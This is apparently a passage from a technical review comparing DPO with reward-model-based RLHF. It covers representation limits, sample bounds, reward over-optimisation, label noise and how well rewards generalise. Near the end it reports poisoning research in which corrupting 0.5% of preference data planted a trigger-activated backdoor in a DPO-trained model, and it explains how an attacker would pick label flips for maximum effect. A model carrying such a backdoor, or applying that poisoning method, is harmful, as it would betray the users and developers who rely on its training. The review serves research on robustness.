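Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the models can represent the truth. They keep unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judge each policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty. There are four combinations:

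| Can the policy class represent the best policy? | Can the reward class represent the true reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| No | Yes | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| Yes | No | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | No | Either can be better; they tie if both classes contain the same reward functions |

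A small example shows why a weak policy class hurts DPO more. A prompt has three possible responses. A and B each have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The policy class is restricted so that the log-probability of C must be the average of those of A and B. A policy can then make C rare only by making A or B rare as well.

Two-stage RLHF learns the correct rewards first. A and B have the same reward, so the policy loses little by giving up one of them, and at β = 0.1 it puts nearly all its probability on the other. Its reward is close to 1 and its penalty is 0.1 × log 3, or 0.11, which gives a score of about 0.89. DPO has to fit the labels with the restricted policy itself. A and B are tied in the labels, so any policy that favours one of them fits the labels worse. The comparisons with C don't help, because they push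 the policy equally towards A and B. DPO therefore stays at one third each, for a score of 0.67. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can get stuck in the same way, even with a sampling scheme designed to speed up its convergence.

The result reverses when the restriction moves from the policy to the reward model. The reward of C must now be the average of the rewards of A and B, and the policy is unrestricted. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy at the reference model, and two-stage RLHF scores 0.67. DPO can still fit the labels, and it finds the best policy, which splits its probability almost evenly between A and B and scores 0.96. The reward model has lost information here, consistent with the data-processing argument, and more labels would not recover it.

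If both classes are too weak, knowing that one contains the other isn't enough to predict which method wins. In one of Shi and colleagues' constructions, the policy has the same restriction as before, and the reward model has only one setting, which scores A at 0.1, C at 0 and B at −0.1. It therefore wrongly ranks the bad response C above the good response B. At β = 0.1 it leads to a policy with probabilities of 67% for A, 9% for B and 24% for C, worth about 0.73. DPO can choose from many more score functions, including this one, but it again gives each response a probability of one third, which is worth 0.67. The wrong reward model does better because it pushes the policy away from C. So a score function that fits the labels better can still give a worse policy, in either pipeline.

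When both classes contain the same reward functions, the tie holds even if neither can represent the true reward. This result is close to Swamy and colleagues' theorem, but Shi and colleagues compare the reward model with DPO's log-ratios directly, so they don't need to assume that any best policy is available. They also construct a case in which online DPO beats both two-stage RLHF and ordinary DPO because it fits its scores to responses from the current policy.

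It is hard to tell which combination applies to a real system. A reward model much smaller than the policy may well be too weak. When the two are the same size, Shi and colleagues expect the policy to have the harder task, because it must reflect the eventual reward in the probability of every token, while a reward model only has to score the finished response.

### The experiments with GPT-2-large

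Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They used a harmlessness scorer built from the same kind of model as the true reward, so they could measure exactly how good each policy was. They first fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 5,000 question-and-answer samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, then trained it on 10,000 prompts and evaluated it on another 2,000. They repeated everything with three random seeds.

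The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, the repeated units that make up its layers. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They used the true reward as the perfect reward model.

The results went in the predicted directions. RLHF did better when the reward model was perfect and the policy was half frozen, while DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trainable. DPO also did better when both models were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

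With a perfect reward model and a fully trainable policy, RLHF and online DPO share the same optimum, but RLHF pulled ahead as the researchers multiplied the reward by larger factors, from 0.4 up to 4. Shi and colleagues had also predicted this. Online DPO's loss follows the true objective closely only while its errors about reward differences are small, and these errors can be larger when the rewards are larger. The two methods can therefore produce different results after a realistic amount of training.

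These experiments favour ordinary DPO less than they may seem to. They all used online DPO as the direct method, and for every pair of fresh responses the true reward supplied the exact probability that one would beat the other. In the test with a weak reward model, DPO therefore learned from the true reward while RLHF learned from a poor approximation of it, so it would have been surprising if DPO had lost. A developer with a fixed set of human labels, some of them wrong, does not have these exact probabilities. The experiments confirm the direction of the theory in small models, with a simpler regression loss in place of PPO on the RLHF side, but they give little idea of how often a reward model is the weak part or how much a developer would gain by removing it.

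### How the comparison depends on the amount of data

With a limited number of labels, the size of each class matters as well as what it can represent. A small class is easier to pin down. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, work this out for simple models in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of the response, and the policy's log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d_P features. They measure how far the trained policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. With n labelled pairs, the error due to limited data grows in proportion to

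- √(d_R/n) for two-stage RLHF
- d_P/(βn) for DPO

These leave out constants, logarithms, a factor for how well the data cover the features, and what is lost by staying close to the reference model.

Suppose both models have 100 features and β is 0.1. With 1,000 labels, the formulas give 0.32 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. A value of 1 guarantees nothing, because rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1. With 10,000 labels, both give 0.1. With a million, RLHF's value is 0.01 and DPO's is 0.001. So at a fixed β, DPO's guarantee is weaker than RLHF's with little data and stronger with a lot.

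But β shouldn't stay fixed. The error from staying close to the reference model grows with β, and DPO can't avoid it by setting β near zero, because the other term in its error would become very large. Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise is a β proportional to √(d_P/n). This brings DPO's error to √(d_P/n), the same form as RLHF's, so which method does better depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features. They think the two numbers could be similar for one-step problems, but that rewards may need far fewer features than policies in problems with many steps.

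So far, this counts slightly against the view that a reward model is dispensable. Nika and colleagues add that language models usually have more dimensions than there are labels, which favours RLHF. But it isn't clear what the number of features would mean for a deep network, and counting parameters instead would make both guarantees useless. Shi and colleagues have since shown that DPO can need many more labels than reward modelling even when d_R and d_P are equal.

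The comparison is more favourable to DPO when no available reward function matches the true one. If the closest is off by as much as ε for some response, RLHF's bound on the shortfall gains an extra 2ε, which further labels don't reduce. With ε = 0.05, the bound can't drop below 0.1 however many labels are collected. DPO's extra term is never larger than 2ε, and it shrinks towards zero if the developer lowers β in proportion to 1/√n. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a weak reward class. However, Nika and colleagues assume that the policy can express everything the reward model can, so their bounds don't cover the case that most favours two-stage RLHF.

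### Over-optimisation as an error that the reward model adds

A reward model that is too weak loses information when it learns from the labels. Training a policy too heavily on its imperfect scores can then cause a second problem, over-optimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls.

Part of this is ordinary selection. Suppose that the true quality of responses and the reward model's errors are both normally distributed, with equal spread. The highest-scoring response out of a thousand is probably good, but it has probably also benefited from an error in its favour, and on average half of its lead in score over a typical response is error. In this simple case, more optimisation still improves true quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score. Quality falls only if something else happens, such as the errors getting larger as the policy moves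 away from the responses that the reward model was trained on.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of every trained policy would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxies, to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture.

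For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a simple curve. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference model, and a and b for constants that depend on the reward model's size and data,

gold reward = d · (a − b log d)

The curve rises to a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is e times as far. A policy has therefore lost everything it gained once its KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

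The gold reward peaked at a similar divergence for policies of different sizes, so larger policies did not need to be optimized less. Best-of-N showed a similar relationship between proxy and gold scores, so the problem isn't peculiar to reinforcement learning. The KL penalty allowed the policy to reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but it did not measurably improve the gold reward at that divergence. Larger proxies and more data did improve the gold reward.

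Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since measured how much more data helps, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe so cleanly. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, and paired them up to get as many as 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

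√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. This fitted their results with an R² of 97% to 99%, and it also held up when they made the labels noisy.

While K is below log M, more optimisation helps. Beyond that, the number of comparisons limits the gain, and further optimisation risks making the policy worse. This limit rises slowly with more comparisons. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the best achievable gain by only 41%.

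The theory behind this formula supports the case for direct methods. Aouad and colleagues prove that their upper limit holds for any policy that learns from the comparisons, with or without a reward model. The limit therefore comes from the labels. Noise in the labels doesn't change the limit's form, and affects only how close to it a policy is guaranteed to get. If this is right, over-optimisation is fundamentally due to a shortage of human data, which a reward model reveals but doesn't cause.

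The theory treats the quality of each response as a separate random draw, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. But real reward models are useful because they generalise between similar responses, and the theory doesn't show whether they generalise better or worse than a directly trained policy. It does suggest that the problem would remain without a reward model.

### Direct methods over-optimise too

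Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in three direct methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with one that falls to zero once the margin is large enough. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

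All three methods over-optimised. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a small β, which allows more movement, many runs peaked after only a quarter of the data and got worse for the rest of a single pass. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. Penalising length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse, so the policies were not merely learning to write longer summaries.

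Gao and colleagues' curve also fitted these results, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as theirs, so the fit is only weak evidence of a shared cause.

Rafailov and colleagues think the cause may be different. DPO has no separate model that could overrate unfamiliar responses, but its loss compares only the responses in the dataset and does not directly limit the probability of any others.

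Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and two contradictory labels. One person preferred the first response to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. If the reference model gives all three the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives the first two equal probabilities. A policy can do this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each one chance in a million and putting nearly everything on the third response, which might be nonsense.

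An explicit reward model trained on the same two labels would also have no evidence about the third response, but it would have to give that response some score. If that score were close to the others, the KL penalty would keep the third response near its original probability. The same gap in the data is therefore more dangerous in DPO, where it can affect the policy directly. In an experiment with short artificial sequences and a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three direct methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

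Over-optimisation is also harder to notice in direct training. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little or no relationship with the training loss or with how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs. A DPO user watching those measures wouldn't see the decline begin, and so needs an outside judge to decide when to stop. Training with a reward model has a similar problem, because the proxy reward keeps rising after true quality has started to fall.

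The study has no runs that train a reward model first and then a policy, so it can't show whether that approach or direct training loses more from the same labels. But it rules out the simplest argument for direct training, which is that without a reward model, the policy has nothing to exploit.

### Where DPO has a real advantage

The equivalence theorems describe an ideal case and give no reason to expect DPO to do better than training with a reward model. The better argument for DPO is that a reward model can be the weakest part of the pipeline. Shi and colleagues interpret DPO's lead over PPO in the original DPO paper this way, pointing out that the reward model there started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes over the data. This is only a plausible explanation, because a poor implementation of PPO could have produced the same result. To test it, someone would have to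 keep the labels and the policy the same, improve only the reward model, and see whether DPO's lead disappeared.

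## Whether noisy labels harm direct methods more

If a reward model filters noise, wrong labels should harm DPO more than two-stage RLHF. In principle, this is easy to test by deliberately reversing some labels, training with both methods, and comparing how much worse each policy gets. Researchers have run many experiments with reversed labels, but nearly all include only one of the two pipelines.

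### How noisy the labels are

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, estimate that 20–40% of the preference pairs used in training are noisy, by which they mean that the label differs from the ground truth, such as an expert's judgment. (This is a different Gao from the one who measured over-optimisation.) The published figures they collect include 19–37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Most of the other figures are for AI labellers, such as 21–27% for reward models on Reddit summaries. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite an estimate of 25–30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

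Some of these figures probably overstate the flip rate. When a reward model disagrees with a human label, the human may be wrong. Disagreement between two people includes mistakes by either one, as well as near-ties and differences of taste. Shared errors lower the measured rate, because two people who make the same mistake agree.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (which has AI-generated labels), votes from the LMSYS chatbot arena, and PKU-SafeRLHF. They started from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing, randomly picked share of the pairs.

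Shen and colleagues report that accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were reversed. At 30%, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. They call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", but this overstates the result, because random guessing gets half the pairs right and only the accuracy above 50% matters. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means an accuracy of 63%, a loss of 7 of the 20 points above chance. Keeping 79% means an accuracy of about 55%, which is hardly better than guessing.

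The flips had a clearer effect on confidence. As the flip rate rose, the models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 0.5. Random flips should do this because they shrink the reward gaps. At a flip rate of 30%, the best-fitting gap is only 0.85, even for a pair that everyone would judge the same way. Calibration improved. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error (the average difference between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predictions come true) fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. Presumably the original model was overconfident, and the extra noise happened to correct for it.

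Lower confidence also keeps a policy trained on the rewards closer to the reference model, because halving every reward gap has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. A developer can compensate by lowering β. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so uniform shrinkage does not affect it. DPO's implicit rewards should shrink in the same way, because DPO fits the same loss.

### Plain DPO on flipped labels

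Gao, Alon and Metzler tested DPO on summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in dialogues. Their policy was T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters provided the preference labels in place of people. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They treated the gold model's labels as correct, then added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. After training, they used the gold model to measure how often the new policy's responses beat the starting model's.

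Below a noise rate of 30%, raising the noise by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained policy still won more than half of its comparisons with the starting model. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the policy worse.

Any method that learns from preference labels, not only DPO, should decline slowly at first and then steeply as the share of flipped labels rises. Flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies the difference between the two responses' shares of the labels by 1 − 2ε, so the number of labels needed to detect a weak preference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is about 3 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. Shen and colleagues' reward models also began to fail at about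 the same flip rates as DPO.

Gao and colleagues also tried increasing β and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Neither protected the policy, and both sometimes made it worse. This fits Azar and colleagues' point that the KL penalty in DPO is a weak defence against bad labels.

The two sets of results measure different outcomes, so together they do not show that reward models tolerate noise that damages DPO. Shen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, which falls only when a model ranks the wrong response first. Gao and colleagues measured the win rate of a trained policy, which also depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Smaller reward gaps can therefore lower the win rate even if every ranking stays correct. Shen and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models, and Gao and colleagues did not fit a reward model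 to their noisy labels, so neither study shows how the other pipeline would have performed.

The noise rates aren't comparable either. Gao and colleagues started with error-free labels, while Shen and colleagues flipped labels that already contained the original annotators' mistakes. If 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong to begin with, flipping a random 30% leaves 40% wrong (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3). Shen and colleagues' worst result, the 79%, was on that dataset.

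### Noise over repeated rounds

Online DPO gives noise more than one chance to do harm. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, trained Llama 3.2-3B on helpfulness data for three rounds. After each round the current policy wrote new responses, UltraRM-13B (a reward model) labelled them, and the researchers reversed a share of those labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano then compared each policy's responses with the starting model's. The win rates for standard repeated DPO were:

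| Flip rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |

Every round helped when the labels were clean, but with 30% of labels flipped, the third round undid nearly all of the second round's gain, and the gap to the clean run grew from 5.2 points to 10.7. Fu and Xue attribute this to each round using the previous policy as its reference model, so that once bad labels have shifted the policy, the next round keeps the model close to the shifted version.

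The test had 1,000 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The drop in the 10% row could therefore be chance. The wider gap at 30% is better evidence of accumulation, but it is only suggestive. Fu and Xue also ran a 70% condition, where the win rate fell to 42.8%, but most of its labels were wrong, so the policy was learning the opposite of the preference.

This experiment used a reward model throughout, but the model could not filter out the flipped labels because the researchers flipped them after it had assigned them. The results therefore give a rough idea of how much an unreliable judge harms online DPO, but not of how a reward model trained on the same unreliable labels would have performed.

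### Both pipelines on the same corrupted labels

Experiments that give identical bad labels to both pipelines seem to be rare. *Provably Robust DPO* contains one, although its purpose was to test a correction for noise. The task was to continue the first 20 tokens of a film review so that the review came out positive. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations of each opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, and then flipped 40% of the labels at random. They trained on 10,000 pairs, with these average rewards at the end:

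| Pipeline | Clean labels | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

DPO lost less than the pipeline with a reward model, the opposite of what the buffer view predicts. But the experiment covers only one easy task at one flip rate, and the DPO score was unstable. It was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so a comparison at 400 steps would have favoured the reward model. The reward model also trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the data, compared with the single pass Stiennon and colleagues used. The extra training may have let it learn some of the flipped labels. The experiment is weak evidence, but a large buffering effect should have been at least partly visible in the results.

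### What theory predicts for random flips

Im and Li prove a guarantee for a family of direct losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. Their measure is the share of new pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, which can be compared with a reward model's accuracy.

The analysis uses a much simplified problem in which the model has two possible one-token answers, each better for half of the prompts. Inside the network, each prompt is a vector with d components, and the vectors form two clusters, one for each correct answer. A number c describes how tightly each cluster is concentrated. The analysis covers the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value, and assumes that the label flips are random.

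If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the error rate is at most a constant times

exp(−d c² / (5(2 + c)))

for any flip rate below one half minus a margin that shrinks as the number of pairs N grows, roughly as √(log N / N). The flip rate doesn't appear in the bound itself. Up to the threshold, noise hardly matters, and with more data the threshold moves closer to 50%. With d = 512 and c = 1, the exponential is about e⁻³⁴, which is practically zero. With c = 1/8 it is 0.47, so the guarantee is nearly worthless.

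For loosely concentrated or poorly separated data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(c²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms. At that rate, raising the noise rate ε from 20% to 40% requires nine times as much data. Close to 50% noise, the expected error rises almost linearly towards one half.

Im and Li checked this on Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of statements about AI behaviour. The model's internal vectors separated one set much more clearly than the other (a distance of 18.3 between the cluster averages, against 5.1), and accuracy on that set held up at higher flip rates. The instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both sets better and was more robust to flipped labels.

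So DPO's rankings can survive random label flips much as a reward model's do, and Shen and colleagues' results differ from Gao and colleagues' much less than they appear to. But Im and Li's theorem covers only early training, and with enough further steps a large network can memorise individual wrong labels.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) analyze both pipelines together in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, using linear models like those of Nika and colleagues. With these models, both pipelines reduce to the same problem, logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The labels enter both pipelines in the same way, and the error in the fitted weights has the same dependence on the share of corrupted labels.

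The remaining difference is coverage. The bound for each pipeline is roughly a coverage factor multiplied by the error in the weights. For RLHF, the factor measures how well the data cover the target policy. For DPO, it measures how well they cover every policy in the class, including bad ones, and is often much larger. If the factor were 2 for RLHF and 10 for DPO, the same share of corrupted labels would add five times as much to DPO's bound.

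This could be an advantage for an explicit reward model, but the proof needs a form of RLHF that picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of all the reward functions reasonably consistent with the data. Ordinary PPO optimises against a single reward model. Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models is closer to what Zhou and colleagues analyse. The results are also upper bounds, so a larger bound for DPO doesn't prove that DPO does worse on any particular dataset.

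### The claim that DPO's error is linear and RLHF's is quadratic

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, makes a much stronger claim. Let γ be the largest difference between people's true preference probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. Guo claims that DPO's shortfall grows at least in proportion to γ, while two-stage RLHF's grows at most in proportion to γ². If γ were 0.1, these bounds would be 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants, which would be a strong argument for keeping the reward model.

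The argument for DPO's shortfall uses labels with the probabilities

(1 − γ)σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) + γ/2

which is exactly what random flips at a rate of γ/2 produce. DPO fits these labels as they are and so learns the wrong reward gaps. For example, suppose the true gap between two responses is 2. With γ = 0.1, the labels favour the better response 84.3% of the time instead of 88.1%, and the fitted gap is 1.68. With γ = 0.05 it is 1.83. Halving γ roughly halves the error, from 0.32 to 0.17, so the error is linear, as Guo says.

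But an explicit reward model minimises the same loss on the same labels, so with unlimited data it also learns a gap of 1.68. Guo avoids this by assuming that the reward class contains a function within a multiple of γ² of the true reward, which holds if the network is wide enough. A wide network may well be able to represent the true reward, but training on the noisy labels favours the function that fits them better. A wider network only gets closer to 1.68. Recovering the gap of 2 requires knowing the flip rate and correcting for it, which is possible in both pipelines.

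Shi and colleagues show that each pipeline's loss is at most its own largest error in reward differences. For RLHF, this result assumes that the policy class can express every function in the reward class. If the error is proportional to γ², the bound is too. Ordinary fitting produces an error linear in γ, so the bound is linear for both pipelines. The square in Guo's result therefore comes from the assumption about the reward model.

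The loss can also be quadratic in γ because of how it is measured. Take the same two responses, with rewards of 2 and 0, equal probabilities under the reference model, and β = 1. Compared with the policy for the true rewards, the policy trained on noisy labels loses 0.076 in expected reward at γ = 0.1 and 0.038 at γ = 0.05, so the loss is linear in γ. If the KL penalty is included, the losses are 0.0064 and 0.0017. This loss is quadratic because small departures from the best policy barely reduce the penalized reward. DPO and RLHF have the same losses on either measure, so using one measure for DPO and the other for RLHF would make them falsely appear to differ.

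Guo's simulation doesn't show quadratic growth either. With the widest network, the reward of two-stage RLHF fell from 0.942 without misspecification to 0.886 at γ = 0.1 and 0.841 at γ = 0.2. Doubling γ therefore multiplied the loss by 1.8, from 0.056 to 0.101, while quadratic growth would have multiplied it by 4. DPO's loss grew by nearly the same factor, from 0.120 to 0.210. RLHF did lose only about half as much as DPO, which needs an explanation but isn't evidence for the theorem.

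### Flips on hard pairs and deliberate flips

Most of these results assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Real mistakes are usually on pairs that are hard to judge, and it matters why those pairs are hard.

Gao and colleagues tested one version of this by comparing random flips with errors that became more likely as the two responses came closer in quality, and with errors that arose from adding random noise to the gold rewards. At the same overall error rate, all three kinds did similar harm to DPO. Mistakes on near-ties might do less damage, since the response wrongly preferred is only slightly worse, but any difference was apparently too small to detect.

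Labeling mistakes are more harmful when they depend on some feature of the responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces label flips whose probability varies from pair to pair and is related to features such as length. It reports that ranking accuracy dropped quickly as these flips became more common, both for plain DPO and for SimPO, a direct method without a reference model. Noise-corrected direct losses held up better, but the comparison includes only direct methods, so it doesn't test whether an explicit reward model would have resisted the same flips.

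There is little reason to think noisy labels would harm direct methods more. Im and Li suggest that their theorem still applies when each pair has its own flip probability, with the average replacing ε. This seems safe only if those probabilities are unrelated to features of the text that the model can detect. If annotators consistently preferred fluent wrong answers, a reward model would learn that preference as readily as DPO would.

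Someone who flips labels deliberately can do more harm with fewer flips. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in a DPO-trained model, so that a hidden trigger in the prompt changed its behaviour. Attacks without a trigger needed about 25%, even with carefully selected pairs. The researchers consider DPO more vulnerable than PPO to simple selective attacks, but they leave finding the most influential pairs for PPO to future work. Part of the difference may therefore be that attackers have better tools against DPO.

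*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds on the fact that, for a policy whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features, reversing a pair's label changes that pair's contribution to the gradient by βv throughout training. Here v is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. An attacker can therefore work out in advance that flipping the pairs whose responses differ most in their features will have the largest effect. A linear reward model has the same weakness, since reversing a label changes its gradient by v. At the fitting stage, the two pipelines are therefore equally exposed, at least in linear models.

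In Zhou and colleagues' bounds for both pipelines, the error from random label flips shrinks as 1/√n with n pairs, but the error from deliberate flips to a fixed share α of the labels remains, in proportion to √α in the general case. If someone tampers with the labels after the random flips, correcting for those flips multiplies the effect of the tampering by 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the random flip rate. At a rate of 30%, the factor is 2.5.

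### An experiment that would decide the matter

A convincing test would start every policy and reward model from the same language model and train them on the same set of pairs, with labels from a trusted source such as a gold model or several experts who have discussed each pair. The researchers would then corrupt 0% to 40% of the labels in three ways, at the same rates for each: at random, mostly on near-ties, and in favour of a visible feature such as length. Deliberate attacks need a separate test, because an attacker would choose different pairs for each pipeline.

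Experiments need a condition with clean labels, because DPO can fail even without noise. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO ends up with a lower expected reward than the model it started from, despite unlimited clean labels and exact optimisation, because the policy class is too restricted. The outcome in that case also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Experiments should therefore compare how much each pipeline loses as noise increases, rather than which one scores higher at a given noise level.

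Comparing DPO with PPO alone wouldn't be enough, because PPO also trains on fresh responses. Four versions would separate the possible causes:

| Training on the noisy labels | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Baseline |
| DPO on the same pairs, after a reward model has relabelled them | Tests filtering without fresh responses |
| DPO on the same pairs, after the implicit reward of another DPO policy has relabelled them | Tests whether the filter has to be an explicit reward model |
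| PPO against the reward model | Adds fresh responses |

For the two relabelling versions, the researchers should train the labeller on one half of the pairs, have it relabel the other half, and then swap the halves. Otherwise the labeller might repeat flips it had memorised. They should also tune β and stopping time by the same amount for each version at every noise level, using held-out labels as noisy as the training labels, since a developer wouldn't have clean ones.

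The test would have to be large. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 1.6 points. The difference between two pipelines' losses involves four win rates, so its standard error is about 3.2 points if they are independent. Ten thousand prompts would reduce that to about 1 point, but measuring the variation between training runs would still require several runs for each condition.

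If relabelling by the reward model helped more as noise increased, and relabelling by the implicit reward did not, that would support the claim that the explicit reward model filters noise. If both helped equally, a developer could get the same filtering from a second DPO run. If PPO lost less performance than plain DPO but neither kind of relabelling helped, the protection would have come from fresh responses or from PPO itself, not from cleaner labels.

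## How well explicit and implicit rewards rank unseen responses

In the buffer view, a reward model should both resist wrong labels and extend human judgments to responses that nobody has labelled. Researchers can measure the second ability without running reinforcement learning, because a DPO-trained policy also defines a reward. They train an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference pairs, then count how often each one scores the chosen response higher in new pairs.

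### Ranking accuracy

A reward's ranking accuracy is the share of new pairs it ranks correctly. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a correct answer. Researchers can leave β out of the implicit reward for this test, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

An in-distribution test uses held-out pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs. An out-of-distribution test changes the source of the prompts, the model that wrote the responses, or the wording of the responses. Changes to the responses are the most relevant to reinforcement learning, where the policy's answers drift away from those in the dataset.

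The test labels contain mistakes too, which makes the difference in accuracy between two rewards look smaller than it is. If 25% of the labels are reversed at random, a perfect reward scores 75%. Two rewards with true accuracies of 80% and 74% score 65% and 62%, so a true gap of 6 points shrinks to 3.

### Training on one dataset and testing on five others

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two kinds of reward across six datasets. They started from three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and trained each on votes from Chatbot Arena, on HH-RLHF or on UltraFeedback, with three random seeds. They then tested every reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on the other five datasets, which included summaries and answers to long questions. Averaged over the three language models, the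 accuracies were:

| Training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Average | 76.7% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 66.3% |

On the same dataset, the explicit reward did better in 52% of runs, which is roughly a tie. On the other datasets, it did better in more than 90% of runs, by about 3 points on average and 7 at most.

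Both kinds of reward did much worse on unfamiliar data. The explicit rewards fell by about 10 points and the implicit ones by about 13, a small difference compared with the decline they share. Some of that decline may reflect differences between the datasets in label noise and in what the labellers valued, rather than a failure to generalise.

The 90% figure is apparently based on averages over the five unfamiliar datasets. In the results for individual datasets with Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of the 15 combinations of training and test data, by at most 1.3 points. For example, after training on Chatbot Arena, it did slightly better on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another collection of chatbot answers. The explicit reward's largest leads were about 5 points.

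Model size has no clear effect on the gap. The average gap on unfamiliar data shrank from 3.7 points with Gemma-2B to 1.4 with Gemma-7B, but it was 3.2 with Mistral-7B.

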